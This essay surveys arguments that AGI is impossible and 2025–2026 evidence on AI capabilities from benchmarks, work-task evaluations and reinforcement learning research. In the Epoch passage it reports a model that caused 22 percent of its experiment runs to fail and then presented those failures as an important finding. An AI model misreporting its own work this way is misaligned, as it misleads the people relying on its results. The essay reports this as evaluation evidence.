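The underlying mistake is to treat a particular case as the worst case. Deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of logical conditions is NP-hard in general but easy if each condition mentions at most two variables, so nobody can call a particular list hard without examining it. Human behavior likewise has a great deal of structure. For example, speakers mostly follow grammar, and chess players follow the rules of chess. Van Rooij and colleagues' result is not a lower bound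 on the real difficulty, although they describe it as one because they gave Dr. Ingenia perfect data and an easy target. They also made her task harder by allowing data with none of this structure.

Learners also differ in their inductive biases, which are tendencies to prefer one pattern over another when both fit the data. Convolutional neural networks, for example, look for the same small visual features in every part of an image, which suits photographs because a cat is still a cat when it moves to the left. No bias is better than any other when averaged over every conceivable problem, but the right bias for a particular kind of data can make an otherwise hopeless problem manageable. Guerzhoy says that ignoring biases is not the error in the proof. But anyone who repaired the proof would have to show that no learner could have biases suited to human behavior, and it's hard to see how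 to do that without a mathematical description of human behavior, which nobody has.

One could instead look for human behavior that really is unlearnable. People can carry out algorithms with pencil and paper, including cryptographic ones whose outputs look random. A learner that saw only inputs and outputs could not learn these. Guerzhoy replies that the learner might also see the intermediate steps, and that code for such complicated algorithms has probably been published and could be in the training data. Removing the steps and the code would make the problem unlearnable but also uninteresting, because no person could solve it either.

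The critique appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which had also published the original proof. Van Rooij and Olivia Guest have not changed their conclusion, and they returned to the subject in June 2026 with *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*. Radboud University's announcement of the article, *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI*, quotes van Rooij as saying that "AI systems can never be sufficiently trained to reach human-level cognition". The announcement does not mention Guerzhoy's objection. The closest thing to an answer is that the proof allows only data that a fast procedure could generate, but Guerzhoy observes that this still includes data in which people talk constant gibberish.

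Children also cast doubt on the conclusion, because every child learns to behave like a human being from a limited number of examples. Evolution had surely built much of the solution into the child's brain already, but that means learning human behavior is manageable for a system with the right biases. The hard part would then be finding those biases, which evolution did without understanding anything.

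Guerzhoy (2026) similarly argues in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* that if no physical process could feasibly produce creatures with human language, then either the standard assumptions of complexity theory are false or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. He would sooner doubt the assumptions. The forum post *Computation complexity of AGI design* explores the other option, extraordinary luck, which is also hard to exclude in Chalmers's evolutionary argument. But there is no need to choose between these options unless one already has a reason to think that producing human-like behavior is intractable, and the proof gives no such reason.

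Even a flawless proof would have shown little about capability, because AI-by-Learning counts a response as a success only if a person might have given it. A program that instantly multiplied two 50-digit numbers would fail this test because no person could do that. Machines could likewise surpass people in discovery without behaving much like them.

### Minds as complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith make the most sweeping claim, that AGI is mathematically impossible. Their October 2026 paper restates and defends an argument from their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. They think the mind is entirely physical, but they argue that computers can reproduce only what can be modeled, because computers run algorithms and algorithms implement mathematical models. If nobody can construct an adequate model of a system, no amount of computing power will reproduce what the system does.

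They define a complex system as one that evolves, is never in equilibrium, depends on its context and has no fixed set of possible states. Its parts interact, and many forces act on them at once. They claim that human beings, together with their surroundings, are such systems, and that mathematics can describe them only partially and for limited purposes.

To make this precise, they use the concept of ergodicity. Let *T* be the rule that moves a system forward one step, *x* its starting state, and *f* any quantity one could measure. The system is ergodic if no group of states traps or excludes it, apart from groups with a probability of 0 or 1. The mathematician George Birkhoff proved in 1931 that in such a system, for almost every starting state,

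(1/*n*) Σ *f*(*T*ᵏ*x*) → E[*f*] as *n* grows,

where the sum runs from *k* = 0 to *n* − 1. The left side is the average over time along one path. The right side is the average over all possible states. In a sealed bottle of water at rest, for example, a single molecule will eventually spend equal time in every part of the bottle, so following one molecule for long enough is as informative as looking at all of them at once. In a non-ergodic system these averages can differ, and one history may be a poor guide to the whole.

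Landgrebe and Smith illustrate the difference with a gamble that they take from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round a fair coin multiplies a player's wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6. The average multiplier is (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05, which suggests growth of 5 percent per round. But a player who wins and loses equally often multiplies their wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 every two rounds, a loss of about 5 percent per round. For players who start with $100, the results are:

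| Rounds | Average wealth | Median wealth | Players who are ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $110.25 | $90 | 25% |
| 10 | $163 | $59 | 38% |
| 100 | About $13,150 | About 50 cents | 14% |

After 100 rounds, the average is high because a few players have won enormous amounts, while the typical player has lost nearly everything. After 1,000 rounds, only about one player in 7,000 is still ahead.

Developers train an AI model to make few errors on past examples, and the mathematics of learning guarantees good results on new examples only if those come from the same probability distribution. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life is non-ergodic, so the distribution keeps changing. If so, even excellent results on past data don't guarantee good results in the future.

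This doesn't follow so easily, because the gamble itself is non-ergodic, yet a program given the results of a few hundred rounds could estimate both multipliers and the odds, work out the averages and advise people not to play. Landgrebe and Smith anticipate this and say that the example is too regular to stand for real complex systems. On that reply, a system is impossible to model because it lacks recurring patterns, not merely because it is non-ergodic. They would then have to show that human life lacks patterns a machine could use, but language, manners, trades and sciences all seem to be full of them.

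Lacking a guarantee of success also doesn't make failure certain. The atmosphere meets most of the conditions for a complex system, and weather forecasters have no guarantee that it will keep behaving as it has, but their forecasts for the next few days are still very useful.

### Does a machine need a model of the mind?

A machine may match a human skill without anyone modeling the brain that has it. Landgrebe and Smith disagree, claiming that human abilities need the whole system to be working. They cite drugs and neurological disease, which can impair thought by disturbing only part of the system. But this evidence about human brains doesn't show that every possible thinker must depend on the same things. For example, alcohol impairs a person's mental arithmetic by disturbing brain processes, but a pocket calculator does arithmetic without those processes.

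People also live in a changing world, learn from the past, and have brains that evolved in environments that no longer exist. If no physical system that relied on past experience could cope with change, people couldn't either. Landgrebe and Smith reply that the brain can respond suitably to new situations "without any preparation", and that this is what intelligence is. But they also hold that the brain is entirely physical, so some arrangement of matter can do this. They don't identify any property of that arrangement that an engineered system could never have. They do argue that people cannot write down the mathematics of such a system, but the brain evolved without anyone doing so.

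Their picture of machine learning also fits a model that developers train once and then freeze. But an AI agent can read today's news, run an experiment or ask a question, and then act on information that did not exist when its training ended. No theorem about ergodicity settles whether agents do this well enough, because that is a question about performance.

Landgrebe and Smith are more convincing when they criticize the idea that existence proofs are enough. Defenders of AI often cite the universal approximation theorem, which shows that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as desired. Landgrebe and Smith point out that this does not show that training will find the right network, or that human behavior is a fixed function at all. They object to the argument from physics on similar grounds, arguing that nobody could measure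 a brain's exact state, let alone the surroundings that constantly affect it.

They are right that nobody will ever do this, but nobody needs to, because a simulation only has to behave like some healthy brain.

Landgrebe and Smith also object that even an exact simulation would reproduce only one path of a non-ergodic system and would not predict an open environment. People don't meet that standard either, since a person's brain also follows a single path and predicts the world only roughly. An exact simulation of a brain, connected to cameras and microphones, would respond to unexpected events as the original brain would, and that would count as intelligence under their own definition.

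### Benchmarks and a testable prediction

Landgrebe and Smith think the test scores often cited by people who find these theoretical disputes inconclusive are unreliable, mainly because test questions and answers leak into the training data. Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to fix real faults in published software. The best models scored near 80 percent. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting results on it, after it audited 138 problems that a strong model had repeatedly failed and found serious flaws in 82 of them. Models from several developers could also reproduce some of the official solutions from memory. On SWE-bench Pro, a successor designed to prevent such leaks, leading models at first scored only about 23 percent, though its tasks are also longer and harder.

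They give similar examples from other tests. Some commercial models could guess incorrect answer options that researchers had hidden, which suggests that the models had seen the questions before. Models that grade other models tend to favor long answers. On Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers, some companies privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best. Developers who aim at a score can therefore raise it without improving the ability it was supposed to measure.

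These are good reasons to distrust particular scores, which can be too low as well as too high. Leaked answers inflate scores, while some of the flawed SWE-bench tests lowered them by rejecting correct solutions. Landgrebe and Smith say that broken benchmarks do not prove their thesis, and that models continue to make more modest progress on tests that resist leaks.

They also predict that machines will fail on new material that developers keep out of training and continually renew, because, they say, machines cannot "cope with token sequences that are absent from their training material". New mathematics is a good test of this prediction. If nobody has proved a theorem before, no training data contains a proof, so leaked answers cannot explain a machine's success in finding one.

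Any such success counts strongly against Landgrebe and Smith's prediction as worded. It also supports the reply that machines can match a rare human skill without a model of the brain, since nobody has a model of a mathematician's brain. It is weaker evidence against their claim about complex systems, because the rules of mathematics stay the same while one works on a problem, and they have always allowed that computers can handle systems that follow explicit rules. A more direct test would be a task in which people and circumstances keep changing, such as forecasting world events or running a business for several years. If machines did as well as capable people at a wide range of such tasks, the argument from non-ergodicity would have failed.

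## Which human capabilities have machines matched by late 2026?

Judging whether machines have matched most human capabilities requires a list of capabilities and a way to count them. Psychologists have developed such a list over more than a century by giving people many kinds of mental tests and grouping the tests that the same people tend to do well on. The resulting Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory divides intelligence into broad abilities, such as reasoning and memory, and each of these into narrower ones.

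Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, adapted this list for machines. They define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Their score gives up to 10 points for each of ten abilities, and a total of 100 means AGI. They applied it to two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025:

| Ability | Example of what it includes | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
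|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Science, history, common sense | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Understanding a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Algebra, probability, calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Working out an unstated rule | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Updating a list held in mind | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Remembering a story or a correction later | 0 | 0 |
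| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling facts without inventing any | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Noticing what is missing from a picture | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribing speech, keeping a beat | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Reading, reacting, comparing | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Whether GPT-5 had matched most human abilities depends on the standard used. It earned more than half of the total points, and more than half the points in five of the ten abilities, but full points in only two. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) concludes that the systems tested in 2025 fail the strictest standard, which requires human level in every ability.

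Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights. A system that retains nothing between sessions loses only 10 points, though one might doubt that it is generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to averaging because a strong ability can hide a missing one. A measure that penalizes uneven abilities lowers GPT-5's score to about 24 percent, and multiplying the ten scores would lower it to zero.

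The 57 percent total also doesn't mean that GPT-5 was 57 percent of the way to AGI, because a benchmark can show that one model is better than another without showing how much better, as *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues. Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-5, although *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) still used the 2025 scores.

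### Abilities missing from the list

The psychologists' list has sixteen broad abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out six that are physical or sensory, such as touch and smell, because they want to measure the mind rather than the quality of its sensors and limbs. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) instead proposes a generality score in which sensing and movement count for half, so a system that reasoned perfectly but could neither sense nor move would score 0.5 out of 1.

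Human tests also leave out abilities that people don't have. *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2021) mentions programs that predict a person's age and smoking status from a photograph of the back of the eye, and others that extract passwords from the sound of typing. No intelligence test includes such tasks, because nobody could do them. A score based on human tests can therefore show how far a machine falls short of people, but it leaves out much of what the machine can do that people can't.

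### Hard questions and easy ones

*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) is a collection of questions, mostly at graduate level or above, in fields from physics to classics. Every question must have a precise answer that is known or that an expert could work out, and reviewers gave no credit to simple questions that AI models could already answer. When the exam came out in January 2025, the best score was 8 percent. In November 2026, the AI company Anthropic reported 74.2 percent for its model Claude Fable 5.2, which was allowed to use tools.

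Errors in the exam's official answers make a score of 100 percent unlikely. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) found that the official answers to 16 of the 99 physics questions it examined were incorrect or physically impossible. If the whole exam were equally faulty, a model that was always right would score about 84 percent. A high score is evidence of expert knowledge and reasoning but not of discovery, because experts already know the answers or could work them out.

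In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) at Google designed a test of the opposite kind, with questions that seem trivial, such as how many of the mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They kept a question only if at least one of several models got it wrong and at least three out of four people got it right. They then wrote three close variants of each, making 136 families of four questions.

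The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98 percent of questions correctly on a single try. Under a much stricter measure, a model passes a family of four questions only if it answers each one correctly four times. The same five models passed 86 percent of families on average, and the best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, passed 92 percent.

Small error rates add up quickly over sixteen answers. A model that was right 99 percent of the time, with random errors, would pass only 0.99¹⁶ ≈ 85 percent of families. GPT-6.2 Astra was right 97.8 percent of the time, so it would have passed only about 70 percent if its errors had been random. It passed more because its errors were mostly on a few questions that it nearly always got wrong.

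People make mistakes on these questions too, so the results don't show that they are more reliable. The human testers, who worked without calculators or other tools, were right 90.8 percent of the time on the original questions in the final set, and all four were right on only 86 of those 136 questions. The comparison is rough, because the researchers had chosen questions that older models got wrong and dropped those that too many people got wrong. They also never asked one person the same question repeatedly.

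People and the models differed more clearly in the kinds of mistakes they made. People did best on questions about pictures and worst on arithmetic and logic, while the models did the reverse. About 73 percent of the models' wrong answers came from misperceiving an image, for example by miscounting objects or misjudging a direction. More reasoning hardly helped with these errors. When Google's Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned at length instead of briefly, the share of families it passed rose by 42 percentage points on mathematical and rule-following questions but by only 3 on visual ones.

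### How long a task can machines complete?

Exam questions take minutes, but much human work takes days. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) at METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, proposed measuring a model by its time horizon. This is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. METR finds it as follows:

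1. People with relevant expertise do a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and METR records how long they take.
2. The model attempts the same tasks.
3. METR fits a curve to the results, on which the chance of success falls as the human time *t* rises:

   *P*(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*H*)ᵇ)

4. The time horizon is *H*, because the formula gives exactly one half when *t* equals *H*. The number *b* measures how steeply success falls.

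A 50 percent success rate is a low standard for most purposes. If *b* were 1, a model with a horizon of 27 hours would succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks that take a person about 7 hours, and 90 percent of the time on tasks that take 3 hours.

The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 reached 4 hours and 50 minutes, according to AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast interview with one of the method's developers. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks by November 2026. They estimate that horizons double about every 3.6 months.

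A model with a 27-hour horizon may finish a task in much less than 27 hours. It also might not be able to stand in for an employee for three days, because employees rely on things they have learned about their workplace, and much of what they do has no automatic check.

The figure is also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data and found that the doubling time barely changed under different assumptions, but that a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. With an error that large, the true value of a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. Better measurements are expensive. METR needed longer tasks because most of its original ones took people eight hours or less (*February 2026 progress report*, METR, 2026). The forum post *We're actually running out of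 benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that having two specialists each do 50 tasks of 32 hours would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost over a million dollars.

METR also tried tasks that depend on judgment, and models did worse on them. When asked to design new tests of AI systems, models produced none that METR's staff considered useful. They were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

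### Can they do real work?

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects, such as floor plans, animated advertisements and data analysis. Human judges decide whether each result is at least as good as a paid professional's work. When the index came out in 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. By mid-2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8 percent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

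Longer projects were no harder for the models than shorter ones, so time horizons don't describe this kind of work. In minutes, agents could finish some digital art that would take a person hours, but they could not transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly.

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that staff at the research group Epoch AI do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results by the standard for employees. A score of 100 percent means that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. In October the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 percent, and Epoch would have rejected or revised all of their work if an employee had submitted it. GPT-6 Astra ran one experiment on other models but set their output limit so low that 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It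 then presented these failures as an important finding about the models.

Epoch tested newer models in November. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.2 averaged about 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models analyzed a data center as well as a contractor would. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, stick with their first attempt and miss the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

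That preference may help explain why models settle for their first attempts, since a model that overrates its draft is less likely to revise it. The Center for AI Safety found that agents did better when a second agent criticized their work and sent it back. But models are still poor judges. One that the center used to grade freelance projects accepted two to three times as many as human judges did.

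Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, is more favorable in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026). He defines AGI as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done on a computer, and thinks Fable 5.2 almost meets that standard. Asked to start a business needing only 20 minutes of his time a month, it screened 22 ideas, chose a newsletter for equipment sellers and read the public agendas of 201 local governments to produce the first issues. Mollick would have been impressed to get the plan from a team of MBA students. However, he stopped before launch, so nobody learned whether Fable could run a business as circumstances changed, which is the sort of test needed to assess Landgrebe and Smith's argument.

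Mollick also asked Fable to recreate a famously difficult literature course taught by the poet W. H. Auden. The first version was accurate but joyless, and the second was a childish game. Fable fixed each problem within minutes of Mollick pointing it out, but had detected none of them on its own.

### Learning over weeks and working with hands

A new employee who is mediocre in the first week may be very good by the tenth. Language models don't normally improve this way, because the numbers inside the network stay fixed once training ends. An agent can use whatever is in its context window (the text it can take in at one time) and can save notes to read later. Reynolds regards such methods as faking a memory.

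If capability means what a system can reliably do, though, the notebook counts as long as it works. It works well for facts and instructions, but it is less clear whether it works for skills that people learn through practice and can't easily put into words, such as an editor's sense of what to cut. Developers can retrain a model on records of its work, but training on new material tends to damage older skills. None of the tests described above follows a system through weeks on the same job, so they don't show how serious this weakness still is.

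They also involve no physical work. In a 1998 passage that Yampolskiy quotes, the roboticist Hans Moravec compared human abilities to a landscape that computers were slowly flooding. Arithmetic was in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving were in the foothills, and hand-eye coordination was among the highest peaks. Robots have long done well in factories, where every movement can be planned in advance, but unfamiliar places are much harder. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed robots tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in their training data, but they made frequent mistakes and were still far from doing a plumber's work in a stranger's house.

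A lack of data is one thing holding robots back. The internet has an enormous amount of text but few records of how hard a hand should grip a wet glass. Real-world practice is also slow, and mistakes can break things.

### Why is performance so uneven?

A system can answer graduate-level physics questions and still miscount mugs, partly because developers can train models most intensively where a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, where such checks are easy. No similar check exists for good taste in graphic design. The leading models also differ in their strengths. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that Claude Fable 5.1 was still ahead of GPT-6 Astra at software engineering.

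Another reason is that models first learn by predicting text, so familiar wording can lead them to a familiar answer. In about 8 percent of the wrong answers on Humanity's First Exam, the model either missed a changed detail and answered the well-known version of the question, or accepted a false premise.

People's abilities are also uneven, but they rarely notice because they use themselves as the standard. Counting mugs feels easier than multiplying 317 by 913 because evolution refined vision over hundreds of millions of years but never selected for multiplication. Yampolskiy quotes the AI researcher Yann LeCun's example of a surgeon who randomly rearranges the million nerve fibers that run from a baby's eye to its brain. No information would be lost, but LeCun is confident that the child would never learn to see as well as other people, because the brain relies on neighboring fibers to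 carry neighboring parts of the picture.

Whether machines match "most human capabilities" therefore depends on which capabilities are counted and which people machines are compared with. The best models now match skilled people on most well-defined computer tasks with a checkable result. On complete freelance projects, they had matched professionals on fewer than one in six by mid-2026. But most adults couldn't complete those projects either, so a machine could fail them and still meet Genewein and colleagues' standard for AGI, which is based on the median person. If physical skills count as much as mental ones, machines still fall well short.

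### Which gaps have closed?

Several weaknesses from 2025 have largely disappeared. GPT-5 lost points for on-the-spot reasoning, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games whose rules players must work out for themselves. The model also scored 98 percent on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and had already helped solve long-standing open problems. Epoch dropped basic chart-making from its test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

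The main remaining gaps are in consistent visual perception, judgment and taste, learning on the job, and manual work in unfamiliar places. Human brains do all four, and nobody has identified a reason in principle why machines couldn't. The visual gap is closing quickly. On the strict measure in Humanity's First Exam, the weakest model passed 4 percent of the visual families and the strongest passed 90 percent, although both models came out in the second half of 2026.

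The impossibility arguments aren't specific to these gaps either. Van Rooij and colleagues' proof, for example, applies equally to an editor's judgment, which machines don't do well, and to conversation. If it ruled out machines with an editor's judgment, it would also rule out machines that converse well, which already exist.

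## Does learning from human examples hold machines to the human level?

One reason to doubt that language models can surpass people is that they first learn to predict what people wrote, including the mistakes. On this view, a system trained to imitate people can at best equal them.

The worry goes back to Lovelace's remark that the Analytical Engine could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Turing considered a variant, that a machine can "never do anything really new", and replied that nobody can be certain that their own original work didn't grow from a seed planted by a teacher. He also thought that people who deny that machines can surprise us tacitly assume that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it. People don't, so a machine that only worked out the consequences of human knowledge could still tell them something new.

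The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked a scientist why models that had memorized nearly all of human knowledge had not made "a single new connection that has led to a discovery". Patel thought a moderately intelligent person who remembered that much would notice that two things cause the same symptom and see a possible cure. The economist Tyler Cowen had joked in 2023 that the models had made such connections and "we just haven't asked them", but he was less sure by 2025, when he discussed Patel's question in Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh’s Question* (2025). According to Slashdot, Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, argued that same year that AI only fills in the gaps between known facts.

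Machines have since made discoveries in mathematics, so the premise of Patel's question is no longer true. It is still useful to see how a system that starts by imitating people can surpass them.

### Averaging out mistakes

The argument that imitation has a ceiling can be stated precisely. Suppose several experts are equally likely to answer any question, and a model learns to give each answer exactly as often as the group does. The model's expected score is then the average of the experts' scores, which can't be higher than the best expert's. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) prove this and then show how a model can exceed that limit.

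A model can give answers in different proportions from those it learned. Developers control this with a setting called the temperature, τ, which raises every probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose 40 percent of players find the best move in a chess position, and the others split evenly among six worse moves. At a temperature of 1, the model plays the best move 40 percent of the time. At 0.5, it does so with probability 0.4² / (0.4² + 6 × 0.1²) ≈ 73 percent. Near zero, it almost always plays the best move, because that was the players' most common choice.

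Zhang and colleagues tested this by training small language models to predict the next move from written records of games on the chess website Lichess, without telling them the rules or showing them the board. One model saw only games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. At a temperature of 0.001, the first two models played at around 1500, well above anyone they had learned from. Most of the gain came from a small number of positions, presumably ones where weak players tend to blunder.

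The third model did not surpass its teachers. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500-rated player does not resemble a 2000-rated player who does. The stronger players' moves were also less varied. Voting removes mistakes that differ from person to person but keeps those that most people share. The experiment shows that an imitator can sometimes beat its teachers, but not that it can discover anything, and Zhang and colleagues say they found no evidence of solutions beyond those of human experts.

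### Combining what different people know

A model can also gain by learning from people who know different things. Imagine ten experts, each of whom is always right in one field and guesses among ten possible answers in the other nine. On questions spread evenly across the fields, each expert scores 10 percent from their own field and 9 percent from lucky guesses, or 19 percent in total. In the pooled answers to any question, the correct answer appears 19 percent of the time and each wrong answer only 9 percent. A model that gives the most common answer will be right every time.

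This model answers more questions correctly than any of its teachers, but at least one of them already knew each answer it gives. Patel was asking for something harder, a conclusion that follows from what two people know but that neither has drawn. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson found one. He noticed that papers on fish oil and papers on Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder, together suggested a treatment, although the two groups of researchers did not cite each other. Having both facts in memory makes such a connection possible, but finding it still requires searching through an enormous number of useless pairs. Zhang and colleagues' theory does not cover this kind of reasoning.

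### Searching with an automatic check

If a computer can recognize a correct answer, a model can afford to be wrong most of the time. Let *p* be the chance that one attempt succeeds. The chance that at least one of *k* independent attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

If each of a model's attempts at a proof has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being valid, the model has a 63 percent chance of finding a valid proof in 1,000 attempts and a 99 percent chance in 5,000. A proof checker discards the failures. It doesn't compare proofs with earlier human work, so a valid proof that nobody would have thought of passes as easily as a familiar one.

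No realistic amount of computing power would let search alone find an answer that turns up once in 10³⁰ attempts. Human examples improve those odds. A program that typed random symbols would practically never produce a long proof, but one that has learned from mathematicians makes plausible guesses, and some of those lead to results that no mathematician has found.

### Self-play

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned without human examples. It started with the rules of a game and a neural network that played at random. For any position, the network gave a probability for each move and an estimate of who would win. The program used these to look ahead through promising continuations, which usually led to a better move than the one the network had rated most likely. It played games against itself, then adjusted the network to better predict the moves chosen by looking ahead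 and the results of the games. The better network improved the next round of looking ahead, and the opponent was always equally strong.

AlphaZero went on to beat the best existing programs at chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led AlphaZero's development, and Richard Sutton credit it with new strategies that changed how people play chess and Go. The argument about imitation doesn't apply to AlphaZero, because it did not learn by imitating people. But board games have exact rules, so a computer can simulate millions of games, and every game has a definite result. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that systems of this kind did not progress to open-ended problems in the real world.

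### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

Developers now combine these methods. They start with a model that has learned from human text, let it search for answers, and train it on whatever passes an automatic check. One common version works as follows:

1. The model receives a question, such as "What is 17 × 24?", and writes eight solutions.
2. A program compares each final answer with the correct one, 408. Suppose two are right. They earn a reward of 1, and the other six earn 0.
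3. The program subtracts the average reward, 0.25, from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, about 0.43. Each correct solution gets a score of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58.
4. The training procedure adjusts the network so that the text of the correct solutions becomes more probable and the text of the wrong ones less probable, in proportion to these scores.
5. The process repeats with other questions, often many thousands of them.

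Nobody shows the model how to reach the answer, so it can develop methods that no person taught it. According to Silver and Sutton, the mathematical system AlphaProof, for example, began with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and then generated 100 million more by trying out steps in a proof checker.

If all eight solutions are wrong, every reward equals the average, so every score is zero and the model learns nothing. When a model solves a problem only once in 1,000 attempts, all eight solutions will be wrong 99.2 percent of the time. Turing anticipated this difficulty. He noted that the amount of information a teacher can convey using only rewards and punishments cannot exceed the number given, and concluded that they could be only part of a machine's education.

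### Does this training add abilities?

If a model learns only from its own successes, perhaps it can only become more reliable at what it could already do. Researchers test this with pass@*k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. Pass@1 measures how reliably the model solves problems, while pass@256 comes closer to measuring how many it can solve at all.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models' performance on mathematics, programming and questions about images before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models caught up and overtook them when given tens or hundreds. In one run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.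 On a set of competition problems, the original model could also solve nearly everything the trained model could. The researchers read solutions to the hardest problems and usually found at least one with sound reasoning, so lucky guesses don't seem to explain the results.

An invented example with two problems shows how a model can improve and get worse at once:

| | Original model | Trained model |
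|---|---|---|
| Chance of solving problem A in one attempt | 30% | 90% |
| Chance of solving problem B in one attempt | 2% | 0% |
| Pass@1 | 16% | 45% |
| Pass@256 | 99.7% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues concluded that current methods keep a model within the limits of the original, but that training on solutions written by a stronger model did extend those limits. They did not determine whether much longer training, or training in which the model acts in an environment, would also extend them.

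In *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, Yang (2026) questions how common the reversal is. Yang retested nine public models, including four that Yue and colleagues had relied on. Only one showed a statistically supported reversal, and only narrowly. None did after a correction for the number of tests. Limits on answer length had also distorted the comparison, because the original models rambled more and were cut off more often. With longer limits and new problems, two small models showed a real reversal and two larger ones did not. In Yang's own training runs, though, all four models trained this way fell behind the original at about 200 attempts and were still behind at 4,096.

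Yang also found that the training affects similar problems very differently. The original model solved each of two competition problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, it solved one 105 times and never solved the other. Hard problems became easier on average, and the losses came from the 2 to 3 percent of solvable problems on which the model had settled on a single wrong answer.

Losses elsewhere could therefore hide new abilities. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that a trained model could solve some problems that the original had failed 256 times in a row, but no longer solved a larger number of others. The gains are limited evidence of new abilities, because a model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average will fail 256 times in a row 77 percent of the time. The researchers also trained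 a model only on problems it had just failed in all eight attempts, using a version of the method that penalizes wrong answers even when every answer is wrong. Its pass@256 rose above the original's on difficult tests.

### When can a model learn to combine skills?

Other researchers build artificial tasks, where they can control what a model has seen. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) describes an experiment in which a model first learned separate operations *f* and *g*. Reinforcement learning then taught it to compute *f*(*g*(*x*)), which its earlier training had left out. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports a conflicting result, in which reinforcement learning extended chains of two steps to chains of three to five but achieved nothing if the model had never seen any steps combined.

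According to Qu, the outcome depends on what the model can do before training. If it sometimes produces full solutions, training makes them common. If it has every necessary skill but never combines them, it receives no reward and can stay stuck, though a few examples of combined steps may be enough for it to start improving. If it lacks one of the skills, it needs other training first. Qu's experiments with three small models fit this account. So does *OMEGA* (2025), in which reinforcement learning improved the skills being trained but left accuracy near zero on most problems that required a new strategy. A well-chosen sequence of tasks can help. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), training in stages raised a model's success rate to 100 percent on one family of programming puzzles.

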